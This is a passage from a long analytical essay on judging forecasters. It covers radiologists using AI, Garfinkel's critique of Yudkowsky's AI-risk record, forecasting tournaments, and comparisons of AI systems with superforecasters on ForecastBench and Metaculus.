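Hospitals face a similar problem when radiologists read scans with help from an AI system. In an experiment published in 2024, 140 radiologists examined chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients and gave probabilities for 15 findings, such as pneumonia or a fractured rib. Each radiologist read 60 patients' scans, with the AI system's probabilities available for only some of the readings. The researchers measured the gap between the radiologist's probability and a reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

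Across all findings, the AI system's help changed radiologists' average errors by between 1.3 points for the worse and 1.4 points for the better. Without help, their errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialising in chest scans and having used AI before didn't reliably predict who would benefit. The researchers used all three to divide the radiologists into those likely to gain more and those likely to gain less, but both groups improved by less than a tenth of a point. A perfect predictor would have separated the groups by about 0.8 points. The margins of error allowed for a gap of perhaps half that, so these characteristics could still matter a little.

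Radiologists who were less accurate without AI didn't reliably gain more from it either. They appeared to gain more when the same unaided readings were used to measure both their accuracy and their improvement, but this was regression to the mean, and the link disappeared when the researchers used different patients for the two measurements. A hospital that gave AI to whoever did worst in last month's audit could make the same mistake and credit the AI with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

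Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally also more accurate with it. Records of their unaided readings therefore help a hospital decide whose readings to trust, but they don't show whom the AI will help. The bail judges' records are more useful for deciding who may override the algorithm, because the judges had its recommendation when they made each of those decisions.

The radiologists also had trouble recognising when the AI system was wrong. When its probability was within 20 points of the reference, their errors fell by about 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points out, which was rare, their errors rose by about 17 points. The experiment used an older system that gave probabilities without explanation. A newer one might make fewer large errors, but radiologists would then have fewer good reasons to overrule it, just as more of the bail judges did worse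 than the better algorithm. A hospital that replaces its AI system should therefore test its radiologists again with the new one before deciding who may overrule it.

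## Eliezer Yudkowsky's forecasts and the weight of his AI risk estimates

A court or a hospital can score a judge or a radiologist on hundreds of similar cases. Public thinkers rarely leave such a record. They make a few large claims over many years, often without dates or probabilities, so listeners have to judge them on whatever evidence is available. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a prominent example. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop the argument that AI could wipe out humanity, and by 2022 Yudkowsky was writing that this was almost certain.

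In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk should get the same weight as those of any other smart person who has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel puts the risk this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage, which he still considers extremely high. He recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments and notes that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him.

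Suppose ten researchers each put the risk at 5% and Yudkowsky puts it at 95%. Ignoring him gives an estimate of 5%, averaging all eleven equally gives about 13%, and counting him three times gives about 26%. Garfinkel defends something like the equal average, in which Yudkowsky's view still more than doubles the estimate.

### The six examples

Garfinkel lists six items from Yudkowsky's past and thinks two of them are fairly clear failures. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) to arrive suddenly by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute first aimed to build a superintelligent AI in time to manage the danger.

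The second failure concerns that project. In 2001, Yudkowsky apparently believed that his small team would build an AI more capable than humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team also worked on a new programming language, Flare, and its documentation promised to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel's impression is that this work has contributed little to AI since. The forecast was less confident than the claims about Flare, since the text that gave the date also called it a guess that depended heavily on funding.

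Garfinkel acknowledges that the next three examples are disputable. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team finding deep insights and writing a program that could improve itself, "a brain in a box in a basement". The program would need little computing power and would soon transform the world. Hanson thought computing power and data would matter more, and Garfinkel thinks the following decade fits Hanson's view better. But Hanson had also praised Cyc, a project that now looks like a dead end, and Garfinkel grants that Yudkowsky was more reasonable on some other points. Yudkowsky's forecast of a sudden jump is also still unresolved.

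Garfinkel's fourth example is that Yudkowsky, by his own recollection, put the chance of catastrophe at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the arguments for it still had large gaps. Many of them assumed that AI would improve extremely suddenly, and a number of researchers later found that assumption less convincing. The fifth is Yudkowsky's use of *coherence arguments*, which start from theorems about rational choice and conclude that advanced AI will behave as if it were pursuing a consistent goal. Several researchers, including Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo, have argued that the theorems imply little about how AI will behave. After reading replies to his post, Garfinkel said he might drop this example because there was a more favourable reading of what Yudkowsky had meant.

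The last example is Yudkowsky's attitude to his own record. He has disowned his early work in general terms, but Garfinkel couldn't find any discussion of why the dramatic forecasts failed. When writing about his early mistakes, Yudkowsky had mostly explained why he took so long to worry about AI.

Only the first two examples are forecasts that have clearly failed. The next three mostly concern how strong an argument was, so a reader who finds Yudkowsky's arguments convincing will not count them as mistakes. They can't give such a reader an independent reason to distrust him, which a track record is supposed to provide.

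### Examples chosen for being bad

Garfinkel calls the examples cherry-picked and says a fuller survey would look better for Yudkowsky. He thinks the selection is fair because Yudkowsky is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. He also warns that he hadn't fully read some of the works he summarises, and that there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something.

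A list of failed predictions is weak evidence about a thinker's accuracy without the total number of predictions. Suppose a thinker has made forty bold predictions and a critic looks for five that failed. If the thinker is right 85% of the time, there is about a 74% chance that at least five failed. If the thinker is right only half the time, it is almost certain. Finding five failures therefore multiplies the odds that the thinker is right half the time, rather than 85% of the time, by only about 1.4.

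The list would be much stronger evidence if a rule had limited what could go on it. Garfinkel later explained that he had started with such a rule. From reading old papers and mailing lists, he had the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career. There are only a few stages, so being wrong in most of them would be a bad sign even for someone who had made hundreds of other predictions. But Garfinkel had used the first examples that came to mind and wasn't sure he could defend them as the main beliefs of each period, so he dropped the claim. He also conceded that the post didn't adequately support its conclusion about how much to defer to Yudkowsky.

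Some critics thought it unfair to use opinions Yudkowsky held at 20, and compared them to a silly school essay. Garfinkel replies that few people that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and devote years of work to the danger. The forecast also closely resembles the one Yudkowsky now makes about AI. This is a good reply to the comparison with essays, but it is weaker as evidence of how accurate he is in his forties, because a person's accuracy can change a great deal in twenty years. Publicly disowning the old views doesn't remove them from his record, but explaining what went wrong would be a reason to expect fewer similar mistakes.

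### Original thinkers and trustworthy probabilities

Ngo, an AI researcher who had criticised some of Yudkowsky's arguments, objected strongly to the post, commenting that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone doing original work. He argues that most of the people Garfinkel compares with Yudkowsky have no embarrassing forecasts because they have made no big claims. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. After correcting for that, he would still defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone else's, because he thinks deference on such large questions is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously.

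Garfinkel answers that someone can be an unusually innovative thinker without having probabilities that deserve unusual weight. The first person to take a theory seriously when others dismissed it isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Garfinkel would still give pioneers some extra weight, other things being equal, partly because they have thought about the subject for longest. But they may be attached to their theories, and they may have been early because they were too confident. If a hundred new technologies appear and five are dangerous, someone who warns about all hundred will be among the first to warn about the dangerous five.

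The two positions are closer on the probability than they sound. With the ten researchers again at 5%, a listener who halves Yudkowsky's 95% to correct for overconfidence and then counts him three times, as someone following Ngo might, gets an average of about 15%. Counting him once at his full 95% gave 13%. The positions differ more on what else the listener should take from him, such as which problems to work on.

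Deferring to someone on ideas also has risks. *The problem of graceful deference*, a later post, rates Yudkowsky as the best strategic thinker on extinction from AI, but tentatively says that deference to him led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. Correcting for overconfident probabilities wouldn't have prevented that mistake, which many people made together by deferring to the same person.

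Copying also weakens another of Ngo's arguments, that many people in effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) moved towards Yudkowsky's position over the previous decade. If he persuaded them, their agreement may show little more than his influence. A change of mind by someone who began as a sceptic is better evidence. Garfinkel mentions Holden Karnofsky, who publicly dismissed the risk, came to take it seriously, and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Garfinkel cites this as a reason to trust Karnofsky's judgement, but it is also some evidence for the view Karnofsky moved towards.

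Ngo also worries that scoring people on their public statements favours those who defer to others before they speak. Someone who reports how things look to her will sound more extreme than someone who has already moved towards everyone else's opinion, even if she is the better thinker. This is a real problem for comparing how extreme people sound, but it doesn't excuse the nanotechnology forecast, because Yudkowsky organised his work around that view as well as announcing it.

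### Whether the exact probability matters

Ngo at first argued that even if Yudkowsky's probabilities on his biggest claims were twice too high, this would rarely change a funder's decision about AI safety, because so much else is uncertain. Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed in the same exchange. Work to prevent human extinction from a pandemic does its intended good only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. If the chance that AI does so is p, the value of that work is proportional to 1 − p:

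| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of the work's value that remains |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% |

Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand, and Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%. Even a funder who accepted the 95% estimate would value the pandemic work only a tenth as much as a funder whose estimate was 50%.

Ngo replied that nobody should take a single number from one person and combine it with other people's views on everything else. He would divide the money among worldviews and spend each share on that worldview's top priorities, much as parties in a coalition divide up ministries. Shah accepted this as a reasonable way to defer but pointed out that someone still has to set the shares. Cutting one worldview's share from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget. So a funder needs some idea of how far to trust Yudkowsky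 under either method, and the record of his past beliefs is one of the few pieces of evidence available.

### How the group has done on AI

A listener who gives Yudkowsky no extra weight has to rely on other people, most of whom also have hardly any scored forecasts. Garfinkel does not claim that his own record is better. He suggests that the average view of smart people who have thought about AI risk is a better guide than one man's view, but adds that these people may overestimate the danger, since people who find it worrying are more likely to study it.

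The best evidence about a wider group comes from a 2022 tournament whose 169 participants included superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI: scores on three standard tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

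| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, but both expected too much of climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both fields, which made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, but that is a poor reason to treat them as equally reliable on AI, just as the specialist's total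 was a poor guide to her accuracy on hard questions.

Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The pooled median was about one standard deviation better than the individuals but showed no sign of beating the trend rule. Four AI questions are too few to measure anyone's skill, especially because all four outcomes depended partly on how fast language models improved.

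Later evidence supports the same conclusion. The institute now runs LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a difficult programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert appears to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

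Fast progress on AI benchmarks doesn't guarantee equally fast change elsewhere. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of forecasts on the website Metaculus, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, though luck could explain that.

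In 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines this as AI that outperforms very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The benchmark record is a reason to suspect that this date is too late, but it doesn't show by how much, because doing every desk job in the economy is a different achievement from passing a programming test.

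### What an Olympiad gold medal was worth

Yudkowsky had also made a forecast about the Olympiad. In November 2021, he and Paul Christiano, a much less pessimistic AI safety researcher, were looking for a disagreement that would resolve soon. Christiano describes the result in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the chance of an AI winning gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at no more than 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Just before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* noted that no system had yet reached gold, though Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems the year before. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. According to a comment under Christiano's post, he confirmed that the prediction had come true.

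Neither man expected this, since both thought it unlikely. But Yudkowsky thought it twice as likely, and that ratio determines how much the event should shift a listener's trust:

new odds = old odds × (16% / 8%) = old odds × 2

These are the odds that Yudkowsky's view, rather than Christiano's, is the right guide to questions like this one. A listener who began at 50% should move to 67% in Yudkowsky's favour. One who began at 20% should move to 33%, and would still trust Christiano more. Christiano called the doubling of the odds one "bit" of credit. If no AI had won, the ratio would have been 92% to 84% in Christiano's favour, or about an eighth of a bit.

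It takes many forecasts like these to tell which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose Yudkowsky's 16% is exactly right for a long series of similar questions, and Christiano keeps saying 8%. Yudkowsky gains one bit on Christiano in 16% of the questions and loses about an eighth of a bit in the rest, an average gain of 0.05 bits per question. He would need about twenty questions to expect a one-bit lead.

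Even doubling the odds is probably too much for a listener who cares about the two men's views of AI in general. One commenter suggested multiplying the odds by about 1.05, since neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano largely agreed and said it would be reasonable not to update much. He saw the bet mainly as a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. The ratio is also slightly uncertain. In a comment on the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano recalls giving less than 4% early in the conversation, with a deadline at the end of 2025. At 4% the ratio would be 4, though he raised his figure after looking at past problems.

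The same event counts more heavily against the superforecasters. The ratio is about 7 in Yudkowsky's favour against their 2.3%, and about 1.9 against the tournament experts' 8.6%. The comparison is rough because the tournament took place months later and its question was worded differently. Still, it suggests that on this question Yudkowsky, Christiano and the experts were closer to each other than to the superforecasters, who were chosen for their accuracy on world politics.

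The medal can support Yudkowsky's later forecast about timing while counting against his 2008 picture of how AI would be developed. The systems came from Google and OpenAI, two of the largest AI developers, not from a small team with little computing power.

### From scored questions to human extinction

A forecast of human extinction cannot be scored like a forecast about the Olympiad, because if it came true, nobody would be left to record its success. The other half of Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast, that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, can be scored, and it was wrong.

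The 2022 tournament tested whether accuracy on short-range questions was correlated with views of long-range risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero, and the most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about catastrophe than the least accurate quarter. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 38 questions measure individual skill poorly and luck in the scores would hide a modest link. Still, the result doesn't support the claim that good forecasters have shown the risk to be low, or that the people who foresaw rapid progress have shown it to be high.

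There is still a case for using short-range records. Overconfidence may well carry over from one subject to another, so if someone has often given 90% odds to things that didn't happen, there is reason to doubt their next 90% estimate. Forecasts of AI progress also bear on part of the argument for catastrophe. If superforecasters think extinction from AI is unlikely because they expect AI to improve slowly, their record of forecasting AI test results counts against that reason.

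The difficulty is how little of the argument those forecasts reach. Suppose a reader divides the risk into three steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Reader's probability |
|---|---|
| AI far more capable than humans arrives this century | 60% |
| Its developers fail to keep it under control | 20% |
| The failure kills everyone | 50% |
| All three | 6% |

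If rapid progress convinces the reader that the first step is certain, the total rises only to 10%. Reaching 95% would take an average of more than 98% per step. Faster progress could also raise the second figure by leaving less time for safety research. If that figure rose to 30%, the total would be 15%. Most of the gap between this reader and Yudkowsky would still come from the last two steps, and an Olympiad medal is almost no evidence about either.

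More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would multiply the odds in the experts' favour by nine, while a no would raise the odds in the superforecasters' favour by less than a tenth. Either answer would again mainly concern the first step. Forecasts of how often AI systems evade their developers' controls would bear on the second step, and people could score those every year.

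## AI forecasters compared with a crowd of superforecasters

Public thinkers leave few scored forecasts, but an AI system can answer hundreds of questions in a day and build a long record within months. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuing test that compares such systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems had probably matched the superforecasters. How far this result justifies trusting AI forecasters depends on what the test compares.

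### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks, ForecastBench tests AI systems on 500 yes/no questions about the future. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from public statistics. An example is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its monthly average over the past year. The other half are *market questions* from forecasting sites and prediction markets, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger point out in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that no system can have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them yet.

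The human benchmark is much smaller. According to a pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions in July 2024. ForecastBench scores the median of their forecasts. They didn't all answer every question, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts the average at about eight people per question. (Good Judgment is a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts.)

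The superforecasters and the newest systems answered different questions, so comparing their raw Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty, which it measures on market questions by the squared error of the market price. If the price was 60%, a forecaster said 80% and the event happened, the market's squared error is 0.16 and the forecaster's is 0.04, so the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.16 = −0.12. A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dominus calculates that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their resolved market questions and the market had 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173 on average.

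For dataset questions, which have no market price, ForecastBench estimates one effect for each question and one for each forecaster. Systems that answered questions in several rounds make it possible to compare forecasters across rounds. If the superforecasters beat model A by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and model B beats model A by 0.02 on questions from 2025, the superforecasters' estimated lead over model B is about 0.01. The overall score is the average of the market score and the dataset score.

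Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted these scores to a *Brier Index*, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one with perfect foresight scores 100. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026), the conversion doesn't change the rankings.

### The July 2026 result

In October 2025 the superforecasters still led comfortably, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected the two scores to be equal in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

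Cassi AI had the leading system in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters and got a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so luck could also explain their gaps. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which the institute says no AI system had done before.

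A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equal, because a real difference can go undetected in a noisy comparison. On market questions, Dominus found that Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173, a difference of about 0.005. The intervals around those two figures imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference, so the data are compatible with anything from a 0.03 lead for the system to a 0.02 lead for the superforecasters. The entire overall gap between the superforecasters and GPT-4.5 nine months earlier was 0.02.

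The institute gives similar caveats. It says the results are more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than with beating them, and warns that the comparison with forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### One system against the median of a crowd

When the Forecasting Research Institute posted the October findings on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected to comparing a single language model with the median of a crowd, because the median is usually more accurate than any particular member. The reader suggested comparing one model with one person, or a crowd of models with a crowd of people.

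Suppose individual superforecasters have an average Brier score of 0.100, and their forecasts typically lie 12 percentage points from the group's mean. The rule for averaged estimates then gives the mean forecast a score of 0.100 − 0.12² ≈ 0.086, and the median would usually do about as well. A system that also scored 0.086 would tie with the crowd but clearly beat the average superforecaster. So if the best systems really match the crowd's median, they are probably better than most of the individual superforecasters in the group.

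But comparing Cassi's system with the superforecasters' median is closer to comparing two crowds than to comparing one forecaster with a crowd. The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human crowd was weak because the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the company's own teams discuss questions and revise their answers. The company also normally assigns at least 16 people to a question, but the extra people would probably help little. In the example above, going from eight people to 16 improves the crowd's score by only about 0.001 if the errors the forecasters don't share are independent. Teamwork could matter more, since it helped in the Good Judgment Project's randomised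 experiments.

The complaint about updating is weaker as a charge of unfairness, because AI systems also give only one forecast for each market question. But the lack of updating matters to a client who would pay for a forecast that changes with the news. A system that reaches parity on ForecastBench has matched about eight superforecasters working mostly alone, a lower standard than matching a team that works on a question for weeks.

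### How 57 questions came to count for half

By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. Each kind makes up half of the overall score, so one market question counts about nine times as much as one dataset question. If luck affects every question equally, about 90% of the luck in the overall score comes from the 57 market questions. The score is then about as reliable as one from 206 equally weighted questions, even though it uses 578.

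A single outcome can therefore matter a lot. Suppose the superforecasters gave an event a 90% chance and the market gave it 70%. The superforecasters' average lead over the market would differ by 0.007, two-fifths of their total lead, depending on whether the event happened.

There is still a good reason to weight the two kinds of question equally. A program can generate any number of dataset questions, which would otherwise outweigh the market questions. Equal weights also standardise the record. But someone with a market question needs the score on market questions, where the human record is short.

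The two kinds of question also overlap. The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions in some ways the better test of human-like skill, because many of them require judgement about one-off events, while language models are good at looking up data and working out base rates. Good Judgment replies that the institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate data help a lot in answering both. A system could therefore beat people on market questions without being better than them at judging an unfamiliar political crisis.

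### Different questions in different years

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison was entirely an extrapolation. The same problem affects the systems of 2026. On market questions, the adjustment works only if the markets were as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. If traders have become better at pricing these events, perhaps with the help of AI, beating the price by 0.02 takes more skill now, and the adjustment understates the newer systems' skill. If prices have become less accurate on equally difficult questions, the adjustment overstates it.

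Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters led because their questions were ones on which markets are easy to beat. Forecasters generally do better against the price when it is near 50% than when it is near 0 or 100%. Recalculating the superforecasters' lead for the usual mix of prices changed it only from 0.0173 to 0.0179, so an unusual mix doesn't explain the lead. This check can't show whether the markets themselves have changed.

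The Brier Index is also confusing because it can change when the forecasts don't. The superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August on the same forecasts. The leaderboard converts a lead over the market into an ordinary-looking score by adding the average difficulty of all market questions, and later questions raised that average from about 0.056 to 0.077.

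Question difficulty also affects how far apart two forecasters appear. In April, Good Judgment reported that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', 0.059 compared with 0.039. With August's average difficulty, the same two leads would have given errors of about 0.079 and 0.060, making the AI system's error only about a third larger. The difference stays at about 0.02, so it is the better figure to quote.

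### The best of several hundred entries

A leaderboard with hundreds of entries will usually have a lucky one near the top. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster's warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price. At the usual significance level, 437 were worse than the market. The other 90 might have been about as good. Two of them, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, looked significantly better, but about two would have looked that way by luck even if all 90 were exactly as good as the market.

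Dominus then applied the *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction, which limits the expected share of false findings. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the k-th to be below 0.05 × k/527, so an entry could pass alone only with a p-value below about 0.0001. The threshold loosens only if many entries do well at once. Cassi, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters, with 0.017, did not pass, and neither did any other entry.

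"None demonstrably better than the price" is therefore a fair summary of this test, but the test was very hard to pass. Dominus estimated the p-values by drawing 2,000 random resamples of each entry's questions, a method that can't produce a value below 0.0005. At least six entries would have needed that lowest value for any to pass, so the test would have missed a lone system that beat the market.

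Dominus also argues that the uncorrected p-values are fair for Cassi and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it ranked highest, largely on the same questions. If 90 independent entries were all exactly as good as the market price, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one would get a p-value of 0.004 or lower. So the evidence that the superforecasters beat the market may be better than the evidence that Cassi's system did, even though Cassi's system had the larger lead.

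Early rankings are especially unreliable. In March 2026, a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions ranked four Google DeepMind models above the superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, three of the four had dropped below them by April. In July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters, and some of those will probably drop too because of regression to the mean.

Luck can more easily explain which system comes first than why several developers' systems came close to the superforecasters at about the time expected from the earlier trend. But if the superforecasters were unlucky on their 57 market questions, their benchmark is too low, and every system measured against it looks better than it should.

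### A good score from copying the price

ForecastBench gives entrants to its main competition the market price from about ten days before their forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found that several models, including GPT-4.5, copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The superforecasters also had market prices, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

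A market price pools many people's judgements, so a forecaster who copies it gets the crowd's accuracy without contributing anything. Dominus reports that the institute ran its own basic models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9, so the typical model made its forecasts worse by departing from the price.

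Dominus's main finding is that 442 of the 527 entries did significantly worse than the price on the day forecasts were due. Dominus describes this as the price the entries saw, but the price in the prompt was ten days older and less accurate (a Brier score of 0.0843 against 0.0767). An entry that copied the price in the prompt would therefore score 0.0076 worse than the newer price. The institute's posts confirm how the benchmark uses prices, but the count is Dominus's own. Dominus also compared the 273 entries on the public leaderboard with the older price, and 204 of them, or 75%, did no better than copying it. This supports a milder version of the conclusion that most entries add nothing to the price.

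An entry's usefulness to someone who can already see the price depends on how it differs from the price as well as on its own accuracy. Suppose the market has a Brier score of 0.080 and a listener can combine it with one of two systems:

| | Own Brier score | Typical gap from the price | Best weight | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the price | 0.080 | none | makes no difference | 0.080 |
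| Forecasts independently | 0.090 | 20 points | 38% | 0.074 |

The copier ranks higher on a leaderboard, but only the independent system is worth adding. In the benchmark's first version, copying helped a system's score even more, because the organisers scored unresolved market questions against the crowd's forecast (ForecastBench Team, 2025, slides). Like the proxy scores for human forecasters, this rule penalised anyone who correctly disagreed with the crowd.

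It seems better to rank systems by how much they add to the market price, which is what a listener most needs to know, but this is much harder to measure than accuracy. Subtracting the market's error isn't enough, because it takes the same amount from every system that answered the same questions and leaves their order unchanged. The preprint *Beyond Brier* tried a statistic that estimates the information a forecaster contributes beyond the price. When it compared rankings from random halves of the questions, their reliability was only 0.22, against 0.87 for the Brier score.

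Good Judgment complains that the July announcement didn't examine whether the top systems were still copying. Cassi can't have got its result by copying the price it was shown, because that would have left it behind the market. But it could have gained by looking up a better price for the same event on another market, which would be sensible but show little judgement of its own.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low nineties, and the Fed cut rates. But the difference between 92% and 100% changes the Brier score by only 0.006, the Fed announces only about eight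 decisions a year, and Good Judgment has an interest in the result. The test is better evidence that the AI system relied on the market than that superforecasters reliably beat it.

### Metaculus's contests between professionals and bots

Giving people and machines the same questions at the same time avoids most of these difficulties. The forecasting site Metaculus has done this in six seasons since 2024, and hides the professionals' forecasts from the AI entrants, which it calls bots. In spring 2026, ten professionals and 173 bots forecast in parallel tournaments that shared 99 scored questions. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on those questions couldn't help them on the shared ones. It then pooled the ten bots' forecasts, usually by taking the median, and pooled the professionals' forecasts in the same way.

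The table combines the scores in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* with the latest ones, which Ben Wilson (2026) published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
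| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The interval for summer 2026 follows from the reported p-value of 0.935. In both seasons of 2026, the professionals' lead was too small to distinguish from luck, whereas a year earlier it had been large and clear. This result agrees with ForecastBench's finding of rough parity, but it doesn't rely on old human forecasts or extrapolate between different questions, which are ForecastBench's two main weaknesses.

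The professionals look stronger individually. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four of them did. The bot team could still match the professional team because pooling improved the bots more. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The bots probably gained more because their mistakes differed more from one another. A top professional is therefore still a better choice than a top bot for someone who can use only one forecaster, but someone choosing between a team of ten professionals and a team of ten bots has little reason to prefer either.

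In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, far worse than the best ten. The weak bots were too numerous and too inaccurate for their errors to cancel out.

The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. This shows that AI systems can compete with very good human forecasters, but first place among hundreds depends partly on luck. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, also describes such results as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests.

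Tests on past questions deserve more suspicion than either contest. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. The system was ahead only after its developers applied a statistical correction to its forecasts but not to the crowd's, and its uncorrected score was 0.0999. Its searches may also have returned articles written after the events, because search engines sometimes misdate pages.

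### Using a system alone or adding it to a crowd

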